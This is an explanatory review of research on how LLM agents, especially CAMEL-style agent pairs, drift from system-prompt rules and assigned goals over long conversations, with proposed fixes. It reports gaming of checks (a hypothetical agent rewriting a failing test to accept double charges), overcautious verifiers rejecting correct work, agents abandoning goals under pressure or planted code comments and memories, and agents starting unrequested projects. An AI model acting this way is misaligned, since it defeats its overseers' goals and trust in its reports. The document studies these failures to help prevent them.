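Kenneth Li and colleagues suspected that the system prompt loses influence because the model pays less attention to it. When a model produces a token, components called attention heads each give a weight to every earlier token, and the weights within a head add up to 1. If *a*(*t*, *i*) is the weight on token *i* when the model produces token *t*, the system prompt's share of the attention is:

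π(*t*) = sum of *a*(*t*, *i*) over all tokens *i* in the system prompt

The researchers tracked this share, π, through 12 conversations in LLaMA2-7B, a smaller model of the same family. In the head they plotted, π stayed roughly level while the agent wrote a reply and dropped sharply between turns. The growing number of tokens doesn't explain this pattern by itself, because if the head spread its attention evenly, π would shrink a little with every new token, whoever wrote it.

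Their explanation is that a model's own words resemble the text it started from, while a partner's words add new material that draws attention away from that text. They proved a version of this for a simplified model. If it also holds for real models, a system prompt loses more influence in a conversation between agents than in a long text by a single agent, because the partner writes half of the messages.

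The researchers acknowledge that their measurements show only that attention to the prompt and adherence to it decline together. They also used different models for the two measurements, testing drift in the 70B model and attention in the 7B one, both from 2023.

Xiang (2026), in *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers*, tested the cause by intervening on attention. Xiang gave Pythia-160m, a small research model, two different prompts followed by the same text, and measured how much its internal state still differed between the runs. After *t* tokens, the difference had shrunk roughly in proportion to *t*^−α, so a larger α means faster forgetting. In a late layer, α was 0.65. It fell to 0.25 when Xiang boosted attention to the prompt just enough to cancel its shrinking share, but only to 0.53 when Xiang gave an equally strong boost to a stretch of later text.

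This is good evidence that the shrinking share causes the forgetting, at least in a tiny model. But Xiang also found that attention weights measure influence poorly, because trained models put a lot of weight on the first token without getting specific information from it. The drops in π may therefore overstate or understate how much influence a system prompt has lost.

In a test closer to ordinary use, Xiang also used a system prompt to instruct Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small chat model, to answer only in French, then sent it messages in English requesting the next chapter of a story. The French share of its replies fell from 0.90 in the first turn to between 0.81 and 0.87 later. With a mild boost to the system prompt, the share was 0.96 over the last three of eight turns. Xiang had only 32 conversations for each condition and calls the difference a trend.

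### Split-softmax and repeating the prompt

Kenneth Li and colleagues proposed a fix called split-softmax, which raises the system prompt's share of attention from π to π^*k*, where *k* is between 0 and 1. It multiplies the attention weight of every token in the system prompt by π^*k*/π and the weight of every other token by (1 − π^*k*)/(1 − π), so that the weights still add to 1.

Suppose the system prompt gets 10% of the attention and *k* is 0.5. The method raises that share to √0.10, or about 31.6%. Each token in the prompt then counts about 3.2 times as much as before, and every other token about 0.76 times as much. If the prompt's share has already fallen to 4%, the same setting raises it to 20%, a factor of five, so the proportional increase is larger when the prompt has lost more attention. Setting *k* to 1 leaves the shares unchanged.

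The researchers compared this with two other methods. System-prompt repetition inserts another copy of the prompt before some or all of the partner's messages. Classifier-free guidance runs the model twice, with the system prompt *s* and without it, and exaggerates the difference. If *p*(*w*) is the probability of the next token *w* and *c* is the strength, the new probability comes from:

log *p*′(*w*) = log *p*(*w*) + *c* [log *p*(*w* | *s*) − log *p*(*w*)]

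All three methods make a model worse at other things when applied strongly. The researchers measured this decline by asking questions partway through the conversation from MMLU, a large multiple-choice test on academic subjects. For the same drop in MMLU score, split-softmax kept LLaMA2-chat-70B at least as close to its instructions as the other two methods did.

The average doesn't show how the methods' performance changed during the conversation, however. Classifier-free guidance worked very well in the first round and poorly afterwards. Split-softmax did better than repetition early in the conversation but worse later. Inception prompting needs help mainly in the later rounds, so repetition may suit it better. Developers can also repeat a prompt with any model, whereas split-softmax requires access to the model's internals, which commercial providers don't normally give. The comparison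 used only five system prompts, so small differences between the methods may not appear with other prompts.

Repeating an agent's prompt can greatly lengthen its context. In the earlier example of 300-word prompts and 150-word messages, each agent receives 20 messages in a full-length conversation. Repeating its prompt before each one would add 6,000 words to its context, as many as in the entire conversation.

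A repeated instruction can also be out of date. In *When LLMs Forget What They Believe*, Zhu and Yuan (2026) tested seven models in conversations where the user had changed a rule but a program kept restating the old one. The models obeyed the old rule in 74.3% of cases. When the program restated the new rule instead, that rate fell to zero. Repeating CAMEL's fixed system prompts could cause the same problem.

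*DIAL* (2026) adjusts a model's internal state at every token to maintain a requested quality. This preserved the quality better than a written prompt did when the request came only at the start. Combining the adjustment with the written prompt worked best when every turn repeated the request.

### Drift that levels off

Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025) argue in *Drift No More?* that drift from instructions levels off, although a continued fall in attention to the system prompt might be expected to end obedience entirely. They also argue that reminders can lower the level drift reaches.

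They measure drift by comparing a model with a reference, GPT-4.1, which reads the same conversation and the original goal. Let *q*ₜ(*y*) be the probability that the tested model gives to a possible next token *y* at turn *t*, and *p*ₜ(*y*) the probability that GPT-4.1 gives to it. The divergence between them is:

*D*ₜ = sum over *y* of *q*ₜ(*y*) log [*q*ₜ(*y*) / *p*ₜ(*y*)]

It is zero if the two models make identical predictions. The researchers describe how it changes from turn to turn as:

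*D*ₜ₊₁ = *D*ₜ + *g*(*D*ₜ) + *η*ₜ − *δ*ₜ

Here *g* is the systematic tendency to drift or recover, *η*ₜ is random variation and *δ*ₜ is the effect of any reminder, which lowers the divergence. If *g* is positive when the divergence is low and negative when it is high, the divergence moves towards a level *D*\* where drift and recovery balance.

Dongre and colleagues ran two experiments. In the first, a model had to rewrite a passage over eight turns, always in three bullet points, an academic tone and a set number of words, while it received new requests for a more conversational style or a personal anecdote. In the second, models played customers with a fixed goal, such as exchanging a keyboard, in τ-bench, a set of simulated retail and airline conversations. Their role is much like that of CAMEL's AI user. One customer revealed its date of birth despite instructions not to.

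Without reminders, the divergence fluctuated but showed no steady rise. The researchers then restated the customer's goal at turns 4 and 7. OpenAI's o1 also rated how well each reply fitted the customer's goal and profile, from 1 to 5:

| Customer's model | Divergence | With reminders | Rating | With reminders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.83 | 5.39 | 2.84 | 3.30 |
| Qwen2 7B | 6.82 | 6.38 | 2.86 | 3.38 |
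| Llama 3.1 70B | 6.88 | 6.07 | 2.69 | 3.42 |

The reminders reduced divergence by 6–12% and raised the ratings by 16–27%. But a rating of 3 means that a reply was only partially aligned with the goal, so even with two reminders in a short conversation, replies could have been much better aligned.

The evidence for a stable level is weaker than the evidence that reminders help. To estimate the level, the researchers fitted a line to the changes in divergence:

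*D*ₜ₊₁ − *D*ₜ = *a* + *bD*ₜ

They take a negative slope *b* as a sign that a force pulls the model back, and calculate the level as −*a*/*b*. But if the divergence varied at random around a fixed average, *b* would also be about −1, because a lower value usually follows an unusually high one. Without reminders, their slopes for GPT-4.1 and Llama 3.1 70B were −0.96 and −1.05. The fits therefore don't show whether a model drifted and recovered, or never drifted and differed from GPT-4.1 all along.

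The estimated levels don't all move as the theory predicts either. With reminders, the level fell from 20.4 to 17.6 for Llama 3.1 8B but rose from 14.8 to 15.7 for the 70B model. The paper also reports a second set of divergences and ratings for the reminder experiment. These are very different from those above, though they also improve with reminders. The experiments do show that these models didn't get steadily worse within eight to ten turns.

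### A toy calculation

The difference between the two pictures is easiest to see with invented numbers. Suppose an agent that obeys a rule has a 2% chance of slipping on each turn, and never returns to the rule once it has slipped. The chance that it has slipped after 20 turns is:

1 − 0.98²⁰ ≈ 33%

Now suppose that an agent that has slipped also has an 18% chance of recovering on each turn. If *x* is the share of agents that are breaking the rule, it stops changing when as many agents slip as recover:

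0.02(1 − *x*) = 0.18*x*, so *x* = 0.02 / (0.02 + 0.18) = 10%

| Turns | Breaking the rule, no recovery | Breaking the rule, with recovery |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 9.6% | 6.7% |
| 20 | 33% | 9.9% |
| 50 | 64% | 10% |
| 100 | 87% | 10% |

The two cases look much alike after five turns, so they are hard to distinguish in short experiments. In the second case, reminders can be modeled as a higher chance of recovery. If they raised it from 18% to 38%, the share would settle at 5%.

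Which case applies depends partly on the rule. An assistant that forgets to write "Next request" can include it in its next message, but an agent that breaks a rule against deleting files can't undo the damage by obeying later, so the first slip matters most.

*Can LLM Agents Stick to the Script?* (2026) counts failures in this stricter way. It tested six models in long interactive stories based on 100 movies, and counted a run as surviving only until the first conflict with a commitment in the story. After 20 turns, 42% of GPT-5.2's runs had survived, which corresponds to a 4.2% chance of failure per turn. Only 3.5% of all runs lasted 100 turns. These figures don't contradict Dongre and colleagues, because a survival rate can never rise. They show how often an agent makes at least one mistake, but little about its behavior afterwards.

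### How much drift remains in newer models

The 2024 finding still holds in a weaker form. Several newer models follow a single rule for a dozen turns with hardly any decline, but drift is still common in longer conversations and when there are several rules at once, and some models drift much more than others.

The best results come from Zhu and Yuan. They had a user state a rule at the start, such as answering in exactly three bullet points, and continue with related questions that made the rule inconvenient without mentioning it again. An answer counted as a success only if it both met the latest request and obeyed the rule:

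| Model | Turn 3 | Turn 12 | Average of five turns tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek v4 Flash | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 96% | 100% | 98.4% |
| DeepSeek v4 Pro | 92% | 96% | 96.0% |
| Qwen3.6 Plus | 92% | 96% | 95.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 96% | 94.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 92% | 88% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 64% | 54% | 62.4% |

The researchers tested each model only 25 times per turn, so a single answer changes a model's score by 4 percentage points. Gemini 3.1 Pro did badly from the beginning, but the other six models showed little sign of drift. In a smaller test of those six, success was 94.4% at turn 12, 95.8% at turn 30 and 90.3% at turn 50.

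Canaverde, Alves and colleagues (2026), in *SEQUOR*, found much more drift. They collected 1,446 rules from real conversations with chatbots, leaving out any that models tend to follow without being told. They then simulated 1,400 conversations of 50 turns each with 11 models, mostly ones that anyone can download. Average accuracy fell by 26% from the first turn to the last when the models had a single rule from the start. It fell by 38% with three rules from the start, and by 63% when the three rules came one at a time. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, the best model, lost no more than 12% with one rule but 25% with three.

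The researchers dropped the oldest messages when a conversation became too long for a model, so in some cases the rule may have been missing from the context. That can't fully explain the results, because accuracy still fell by 27% on average in another version of the test, where the rules in force were always recent enough to remain in the context.

The most useful result for inception prompting comes from conversations in which the user replaced the rule every five or ten turns. Accuracy returned to its first-turn level each time, even at turn 41, and then declined again. A model can evidently follow a new instruction even late in a long conversation. This supports ChatDev's practice of starting each subtask with a new prompt, although accuracy often fell faster after a replacement than it had at the start.

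An inception prompt contains far more than three rules, and both agents have to follow theirs, sometimes for 20 rounds or more. The *SEQUOR* results for several rules are therefore probably the better guide, even though the models it tested are weaker. But in both experiments the rules came from the user, and developers train models to give a system prompt more authority. Neither experiment paired two agents with different system prompts, so we don't know whether current models still pick up their partner's instructions as LLaMA2 did.

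### Remembering a rule without obeying it

When models drift, they can often still recite the rule they are breaking. Zhu and Yuan copied each conversation at the point of failure and asked the model in the copy to state the rule, which it could do in 70 of 79 failures (88.6%). With rules about numbers, such as a word limit, models at turn 50 recalled the rule every time but obeyed it 79.2% of the time. All of these failures involved counting within the reply, so the models may have tried to obey and miscounted.

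*Constraint Adherence in Multi-Turn LLM Ideation* (2026) found the same gap when seven models revised research proposals under fixed requirements. Models often restated a requirement correctly but violated it in the same conversation. Four of the seven did this more than half the time according to one judge model, and six did according to the other.

Asking an agent whether it remembers its instructions is a poor way to check whether it will follow them. An AI assistant in CAMEL could repeat "Never instruct me!" word for word and then give an instruction. Restating the rule works better, but not every time. In Zhu and Yuan's experiment, doing so fully restored obedience in 53% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's failures and in 67–100% of the other models' failures.

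Having the agent write its own reminder can make it follow instructions less well. *StateWise* (2026) tested Llama 3.1 8B in conversations where users added and withdrew rules. The model obeyed 88.7% of the active rules in the first turn and 65.3% in the eighth. When a system prompt told it to list the current rules before each answer, it did worse on every measure because the lists were almost always wrong, leaving out some rules and including others that nobody had given. Agents in the echoing experiments benefited from describing their role before each message, but a fixed role is much easier to copy than a changing list of rules. Llama 3.1 8B is also a small model from 2024, and a stronger one might keep an accurate list.

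### Prohibitions and requirements

Models seem to keep following some kinds of rules longer than others. In *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents*, Gamage (2026) had models investigate a fault in a web application after reading a file with eight rules. Three were requirements, such as including an incident number in every response, and five were prohibitions, such as never using bullet points. After 5 to 25 turns, Gamage asked for a detailed report and checked it against all eight rules. In some trials, the context also contained about 10,000 tokens of descriptions of extra tools.

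Mistral Large 3 included the incident number every time, but its compliance with the ban on bullet points fell from 73% at turn 5 to 33% at turn 16. Gamage had separate results for each rule from four models, three of which showed this pattern. The fourth, Google's Gemma 4 31B, broke almost no rules in 363 trials. The amount of text in the context predicted failures, and the number of turns added almost nothing to the prediction.

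Gamage attributes the decline to diluted attention, but that alone doesn't explain why requirements hold up, since they were in the same file. Requirements may hold up because earlier replies serve as examples of them, as they can with CAMEL's "Solution:", whereas ten replies without bullet points contain no reminder of the ban. Xiang found something similar in text that models generated freely. After 512 tokens, the prompt's language was usually still recognizable from the text, but its details were not. The language persists because each French sentence makes the next one more likely to be French.

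CAMEL's inception prompt contains both kinds of rule. It requires the assistant to include "Solution:" and "Next request" in its replies, and its prohibitions include "Never flip roles!" and "Never instruct me!" If Gamage's result applies to these rules, an assistant could keep producing correctly formatted replies after it has stopped obeying the ban on giving instructions, and a program that checked only the format would not detect the failure. Developers could reduce this risk by turning prohibitions into requirements where they can. For example, "Begin every reply by naming the instruction you are carrying out" covers part of what "Never instruct me!" is meant to prevent, and every reply that obeys it gives the agent another example to follow.

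## Keeping to the goal under competing pressure

Goal drift differs from instruction drift because an agent can keep its role and follow every formatting rule while working toward the wrong goal.

Suppose two agents have to fix a bug that makes an online shop sometimes charge customers twice. The AI user plays an engineering manager and the AI assistant plays a programmer. If the programmer stops writing "Next request" after a few rounds but still finds and fixes the bug, that is instruction drift, but it will matter little to the shop's owner.

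Suppose an automated test keeps failing because it detects the double charge. The manager tells the programmer to get the test to pass, and the programmer rewrites the test to accept two charges. Every reply still starts with "Solution:", both agents stay in their roles, and the manager declares the task done. But customers still pay twice, because passing the test has replaced the goal the test was meant to serve. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, use the term "intrinsification" for this kind of failure, in which a means to a goal becomes the goal.

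Drift can be hard to distinguish from sensible adaptation. If the agents discover that the fault lies with the payment company, they should probably stop editing code and write a report instead. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) finds that testers still have no standard criterion for goal drift, although researchers have proposed several. Researchers avoid this difficulty in experiments by using artificial tasks in which almost any action serves only one of two conflicting goals.

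### A trading simulation with two goals

Arike and colleagues put a single agent in charge of a simulated fund's investments. The system prompt gave it a goal, such as minimizing the carbon emissions of the companies in its portfolio. Each quarter, the agent received a budget, growth forecasts and news, and used tools to look up emissions and trade shares. The fast-growing companies all had high emissions, so the agent couldn't pursue profit and low emissions together.

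The researchers then added pressure toward the other goal. The agent read articles about competitors' success and emails from unhappy investors, and received distracting technical questions from colleagues. None of these messages included an instruction to change its goal. Once it had bought the wrong shares, it also read articles praising the new strategy. Appeals to the agent's helpfulness, such as an email explaining that a pension fund needed higher returns to pay its members, swayed it more than blunt demands did.

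To measure drift, the researchers compared each run with a baseline run without pressure. If φ_b is the share of the available budget that the agent put into the right companies in the baseline, and φ_e the share under pressure, the drift score is:

*GD* = φ_b − φ_e, or 0 if this is negative

An agent that invests 80% correctly in the baseline and 60% under pressure scores 0.2.

They tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. All four drifted when the system prompt simply stated the goal. With emissions as the goal, scores ranged from 0.25 to 0.37. With profit as the goal, the two smaller models scored between 0.5 and 0.6, and the two more capable ones scored above 0.9. The researchers then added sentences that called profit the agent's "one and only goal" and told it to ignore emissions completely. These additions nearly eliminated the drift, which is encouraging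 for CAMEL's emphatic style. But the researchers could name the competing goal in advance, which a person writing an inception prompt usually can't do.

Strong wording helped less when the agent had to change goals. In another version, the system prompt told the agent to maximize profit until the fund reached $5 billion, then switch to minimizing emissions. The longer the agents spent seeking profit, the more they drifted after the switch. GPT-4o-mini drifted substantially after 16 quarters of profit-seeking. Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept buying the right shares in all 240 runs, even after 64 quarters of profit-seeking, when its context exceeded 90,000 tokens. Its adherence remained nearly perfect past 100,000 tokens.

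The agents had more trouble undoing old decisions than making new ones. Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, bought low-emission shares after the switch but increasingly failed to sell the high-emission shares it already held. A pair of programming agents could make a similar mistake by writing new code for a revised design while leaving the old code in place.

At the end of each run that combined the switch with pressure, the researchers asked the agent to state its goal. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never named the competing goal, while GPT-4o-mini did in most runs. These agents' stated goals therefore matched their behavior fairly well, whereas some models recite a rule correctly while breaking it.

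### Copying earlier actions

Distance from the system prompt doesn't alone explain why agents drift after a long first phase. The prompt may get less of the model's attention as more text follows it. To test whether this causes the drift, Arike and colleagues replaced the first phase with a single message of the same length that repeated one token. Drift was mostly much lower than with the original first phase and rose only slightly with length.

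They then kept the incoming messages but replaced all the agent's own replies and tool calls with random strings. Drift rose with the number of nonsense replies, and models that had drifted more in the original experiment tended to drift more here too. The researchers conclude that agents copy the pattern of their earlier actions, but they call this evidence only suggestive because most of the correlations weren't statistically significant. The test is also an imperfect model of goal drift, because an agent that copies nonsense can't use its tools and so gets a high drift score without pursuing any other goal.

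In a final test, two models continued each other's histories. GPT-4o-mini drifted less when it continued Claude 3.5 Sonnet's history than when it continued its own. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never bought the wrong shares when continuing its own history, but sometimes did when continuing GPT-4o-mini's. Most of these differences were also not statistically significant, but they suggested that one agent's drift could pass to another.

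### Taking over from an agent that has drifted

Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, tested this with newer models in the same trading simulation. They used a score that can return to zero if an agent corrects itself. Let *G*ₜ be the money in shares that serve the goal at step *t*, *C*ₜ the money in shares that serve the competing goal, and *B*ₜ the total budget. The score is:

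*GD*ₜ = 0.5 − 0.5(*G*ₜ − *C*ₜ)/*B*ₜ

An agent with 70% of its money in the right shares and 30% in the wrong ones scores 0.3.

GPT-4o-mini drifted again under direct pressure for 30 quarters, but the newer models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Alibaba showed no drift or almost none. The researchers then had each newer model take over, for ten quarters, a single run in which GPT-4o-mini had already drifted from profit toward emissions. The system prompt still set profit as the only goal.

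Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had both resisted the direct pressure, continued the drift and generally made it worse. Qwen described renewable energy as part of "our commitment to sustainability". Models that reasoned before acting did better, but even with reasoning, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 often recognized the right goal without fully returning to it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to it fully. Every model inherited the same history, so a different history might have changed the ranking.

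The researchers also had GPT-4o-mini pursue low emissions as a temporary goal for 32 quarters, then continue for ten more when it should have been pursuing profit. Of the models that took over from it, only GPT-5.1 consistently returned to zero drift within ten quarters. Most of the others correctly identified profit as the new goal and spent new money accordingly, but kept the old environmental shares, so asking them to state their goal would have revealed little of the drift.

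Another experiment kept the same model throughout but, after 15 quarters, changed the goal in its system prompt from maximizing profit to minimizing emissions, without announcing the change. Qwen3-235B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning usually kept seeking profit. With reasoning, Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually noticed the change, and in one run it remarked that it had been doing "the complete opposite of my mandate". The GPT and Gemini models switched reliably. An agent in a copied session in CAMEL's current library might likewise follow the old conversation instead of its new task, so it is safer to start with an empty history or at least announce the change.

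The same models did better in a simulated emergency room, where the system prompt told them to put insured patients ahead of uninsured ones whatever their condition. Only Qwen3-235B still drifted notably after taking over from GPT-4o-mini under pressure. Menon and colleagues think the models may have done better because the task, sorting a queue, was simpler. An agent that drifted would put the sickest patients first, which most people would prefer. A drift score therefore measures how closely an agent keeps to its assigned goal, even if the goal is bad.

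### A more explicit system prompt

When agents in these experiments failed to sell old shares, they may have misunderstood their instructions. The prompt from 2025 told them to use their entire quarterly budget for profit but didn't mention money they had already invested. Menon and colleagues added a sentence saying that the budget included earlier investments, which the agents could sell if better ones were available. They then repeated the takeover from GPT-4o-mini with both prompts.

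The sentence helped GPT-5-mini most. It had struggled to return fully to the goal under the vaguer prompt, but did so consistently under the explicit one. Most of the other models improved slightly or not at all, and Gemini 2.5 Flash drifted marginally more. Some of GPT-5-mini's apparent goal drift was therefore probably uncertainty about what the goal required. Models such as Qwen3-235B, however, continued to drift even with clear instructions.

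CAMEL's prompts have a similar gap. They include an instruction to both agents never to forget the task, but none about what to do with finished work that no longer serves it. A line such as "Replace any earlier solution that conflicts with the task" would be easy to add, although the results for the other models suggest that it might not be enough.

### A context half written by a partner

In inception prompting, an agent's partner writes half of the conversation in its context, so the agent can be exposed to its partner's drift without taking over a job from it. After ten rounds of work on the test in the online shop, the programmer's context contains ten misguided instructions and ten replies that obeyed them, but only one description of the original task.

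The programmer might drift because it obeys its partner or because it copies its own earlier replies, and a model that resists one may not resist the other. Menon and colleagues tested obedience by setting profit as the goal in the system prompt, then telling the agent in a user message to minimize emissions instead. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini kept to the system prompt in every run. Qwen3-235B was the next most likely to keep to it, although it had readily continued GPT-4o-mini's drift. The Gemini models usually followed the user message, although they had switched goals reliably when the system prompt changed. A developer choosing a model for the AI assistant would have to test both kinds of resistance.

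These results are also a reason to be cautious about pairing a strong model with a cheap one. Kim and colleagues compared weak and strong directors but didn't test whether a director's drift spread to its workers.

Starting each subtask with a fresh context, as ChatDev does, removes the misleading examples but would still pass on the rewritten test. Rules can also change meaning when one agent summarizes them for another. In *Safe Multi-Agent Behavior Must Be Maintained, Not Merely Asserted*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) give the example of a rule against deleting files outside one folder that becomes "clean up irrelevant files". They argue that the surrounding program should store such rules separately and check important actions against them, instead of relying on agents to relay them.

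### Comments in the code

Agents that use tools also read text that neither the person nor the partner agent wrote. Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, gave programming agents 12 requests in a row and a system prompt that favored one value over another. In a payment program, for example, the prompt told the agent to save time by relying on an earlier login check, while comments in the code argued for checking again before each sensitive operation.

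GPT-5-mini followed the prompt at first, but by the ninth request it broke the rule in every run. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok Code Fast 1 rarely broke it. When the prompt favored security and the comments favored speed or convenience, the agents drifted very little. They gave up an instruction more readily when the comments appealed to a value that developers probably emphasize in training. The exception was Grok Code Fast 1, which stopped protecting people's private data in response to comments about usefulness.

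GPT-5-mini was among the most resistant models in the trading simulation and the least resistant here, so a model that keeps to one goal may easily abandon another. Anyone who can add comments to the code could invent a security concern to stop an agent from doing legitimate work, though some people would be glad that the agent insisted on security.

### When a role's objective displaces the task

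In a team, the competing aim can come from an agent's own role. A verifier is there to catch mistakes, but the team needs a correct answer within a reasonable time. Shen, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems*, describe a verifier that kept rejecting answers that already met the goal, so its team kept revising them. They interpret this as goal drift, because the verifier put its aim of approving only answers beyond doubt ahead of the shared task. Their remedy is to train another agent to intervene during the work.

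They also added a verifier to a single search agent and measured the effect on seven sets of questions. The average score fell from 42.7 to 41.6, and the agent needed 7.8 steps per question instead of 6.4. After training, the same verifier raised the score to 44.9, which suggests that the original verifier was partly bad at judging answers. An observer can't easily distinguish a verifier that overemphasizes rigor from one that can't recognize a correct answer. A better description of the shared goal might help the first, but the second needs a more capable model or an outside check.

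Whatever its cause, rejecting good work can do more than waste time. Wu, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Verify, Repair, Repeat, or Stop?*, model what happens when a program sends every answer back for repair. Let *Q*ₜ be the share of answers that are correct after *t* rounds, α the chance that a repair fixes a wrong answer, and β the chance that it spoils a correct one:

*Q*ₜ₊₁ = (1 − β)*Q*ₜ + α(1 − *Q*ₜ)

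If 80% of the answers are correct, and each round of repair fixes 30% of the wrong ones (α) but spoils 20% of the correct ones (β), then 70% are correct after one round. Further rounds bring the share down toward α/(α + β), or 60%. In some of the researchers' tests, repair spoiled close to 94% of the correct answers. In a deliberately difficult arithmetic test, a method that stopped when further repair seemed likely to do harm had a final share of correct answers 60.6 percentage points higher than five compulsory rounds did.

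Verifiers can also be too lenient. *TeamBench* (2026) examined 384 cases in which verifiers wrongly approved a team's work. Some hadn't looked at the evidence, some had repeated the worker's claim that the task was complete, and some had edited the work instead of judging it. Such editing happened 3.6 times more often when only the prompts assigned the roles. Where a single agent would already have scored at least 0.90, the verifiers' edits lowered the score by about 10 points.

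CAMEL gives both agents the same task and tells them they share an interest in it, which should reduce such conflicts. But its AI user both directs and judges the work, so ChatDev's code reviewer is a closer counterpart to the verifier. The reviewer may keep finding faults in a program that is good enough, so its prompt should also describe acceptable work.

### Memories from earlier work

If the program stores a verifier's mistaken objections, they can persist after the conversation ends. *Viva La Vida* (2026), on agents searching for mathematical proofs, reports that critiques stored by the system's own verifier became a hazard for later attempts. No attacker was involved, unlike in earlier work by other researchers, which showed that an attacker can mislead an agent by planting false memories.

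Even accurate memories can mislead an agent. In *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents*, Dabas, Jeong and colleagues (2026) stored facts about a user's private life in an agent's memory, then gave the agent an unrelated professional task. In one scenario, the user liked to skim novels, and the agent had to merge a large product catalog. The task required a comprehensive check of the data, but the memory could lead the agent to choose a quick one.

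The researchers tested eight models in 105 such scenarios and measured what share of the important tool settings worsened compared with a run without memories. Neutral memories worsened 5–12% of the settings, while memories that suggested impatience, thrift or a similar trait worsened 38–83%. The effect remained when the agent learned these facts through conversation and one of three common memory programs selected what to store. These programs often dropped the private context and kept the preference as a general rule.

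These figures describe the worst case, because the researchers had repeatedly rewritten each scenario to produce as much drift as possible. When they swapped the memories between scenarios, the effect on GPT-5.4 fell to 41% of its original size, while the effect on Gemini 3.1 Pro fell only to 85%. Telling GPT-5.4 to ignore irrelevant memories reduced the share of worsened settings from 50% to 33%, still far above the 7% with neutral memories.

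Removing all personal memories would also have a drawback, because some are relevant to the task. In the trading-bot example, a memory that the person is careful with money would have supplied the limit on risk that the task description lacked. Dabas and colleagues tested a filter on harder cases where some memories were relevant. It kept only 61.0% of the relevant ones and let through 10.3% of the irrelevant ones. A person could instead review the memories before the conversation and write the relevant ones into the task.

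### From single agents to cooperating pairs

Most of these experiments tested one agent at a time. The trading results show that a model can be misled by a history it should have questioned, but the drift scores probably don't apply to a CAMEL pair. The simulated fund kept receiving messages in favor of a competing goal, whereas nobody in an ordinary CAMEL conversation argues against the task. A competing goal there is more likely to arise from a subtask, as in the online shop.

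Results are better for long projects without such pressure. In *3D GameDev Arena* (Bai, Jian and colleagues, 2026), agents running on recent models, including GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, built computer games from scratch. A lead agent wrote a plan, and another agent carried it out with the help of subagents. Runs averaged about 1,000 model calls, yet in the logs the agents rarely lost track of the goal. However, the task descriptions were at least 2,500 words long and included detailed criteria for success, far more than a typical CAMEL task provides.

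Working with a partner could make an agent more or less likely to drift. The AI user has its own copy of the task and may notice when the assistant strays. GPT-4o-mini also drifted less when given a history written by a better model, so a reliable partner might help a weaker one. But if both agents run on the same model, they may adopt the same wrong aim and reinforce it by agreeing with each other. Researchers could test this by putting a CAMEL pair in the trading simulation, giving one agent a history in which it has already drifted, and checking whether its partner corrects it or drifts too.

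## Knowing when the task is finished

A person talking to a chatbot ends the conversation when they have what they need or give up. Inception prompting leaves this decision to the AI user, a model that can't ask the person whether the result is good enough. It can stop too early, as it did when it declared the broken trading bot finished, or keep going after the work is done. Stopping too early is usually worse for the person, who gets an unfinished result described as complete. But going on too long costs money, and later changes can spoil work that was already correct.

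### Flake replies and endless goodbyes

In a flake reply, the AI assistant promises to do the work but doesn't do it. Suppose the trader asks for a function that reads share prices, and the programmer answers, "I will write the function now." A CAMEL agent does nothing between messages, so the function won't exist unless the trader asks again. An AI user that mistakes the promise for a solution may move on to the next step and later declare the task done even though the function was never written.

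Li and colleagues also saw conversations continue when there was nothing left to say. The agents kept thanking each other or saying goodbye, and in some cases they recognized that they were in a loop but still couldn't break out of it. This is probably because the surrounding program passes every message to the other agent and requests a reply, so an agent can't end the conversation by falling silent, as a person would. If one agent suggests stopping, the program passes that message on too, and the other agent politely replies that it agrees.

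Newer agents can also keep each other going if their instructions don't say when to stop. In *Agents of Chaos* (2026), researchers told two agents on the chat service Discord to answer each other's messages with their thoughts and a follow-up question. The exchange lasted at least nine days and used about 60,000 tokens. The agents were following their instructions by continuing, since every message contained a question and nobody had told them when to stop. They also started a project that nobody had requested, a protocol for coordinating with each other. The researchers designed this test after an earlier scare over an apparent infinite loop, which a person had kept going by stepping in every few messages.

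Some loops are harder to notice than a string of goodbyes. *Constitutional Gating and Deterministic Recovery for Multi-Agent LLM Negotiation* (2026) describes "polite loops" among sales agents, in which an agent writes fluent, relevant messages but responds to each rejection by repeating the same approach in new words. A program that looks for identical messages would miss these loops.

### Five termination conditions

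CAMEL's program ends a conversation when any one of five conditions applies:

| Condition | What ends the conversation | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Code word | The AI user sends the code word for a finished task | The AI user's judgment |
| Missing instructions | The AI user gives no instruction for three rounds | The AI user's messages |
| Instruction from the assistant | The AI assistant instructs the AI user | The AI assistant's messages |
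| Token limit | Either agent reaches the limit of what gpt-3.5-turbo can read | Length |
| Message limit | The conversation reaches 40 messages | Length |

An agent can end the conversation itself only by using the code word. The program enforces the other four conditions regardless of how the agents assess their progress. If the agents keep exchanging goodbyes, the rule about missing instructions ends the conversation, but only after three rounds.

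No stopping condition targets flake replies, so if the AI user keeps giving instructions and the assistant keeps making promises, the conversation can continue until it reaches a length limit. This can also happen in a polite loop where the AI user keeps rewording an instruction.

CAMEL's prompt also gives the AI user no way to end a task that turns out to be impossible, because the code word is only for tasks the assistant has solved. If the trading bot depends on a service that has shut down, the AI user can only continue until the message limit or falsely declare success.

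Cemri and colleagues recorded a similar case in AG2, a framework formerly called AutoGen. A mathematics problem about gift bows left out how much ribbon there was. One agent correctly answered that the problem needed more information, but the other kept replying "Continue". The researchers later rewrote the prompt to tell the agents to answer "None" if a problem lacked the necessary data. CAMEL could have a second code word for tasks that the agents can't complete, followed by an explanation for the person.

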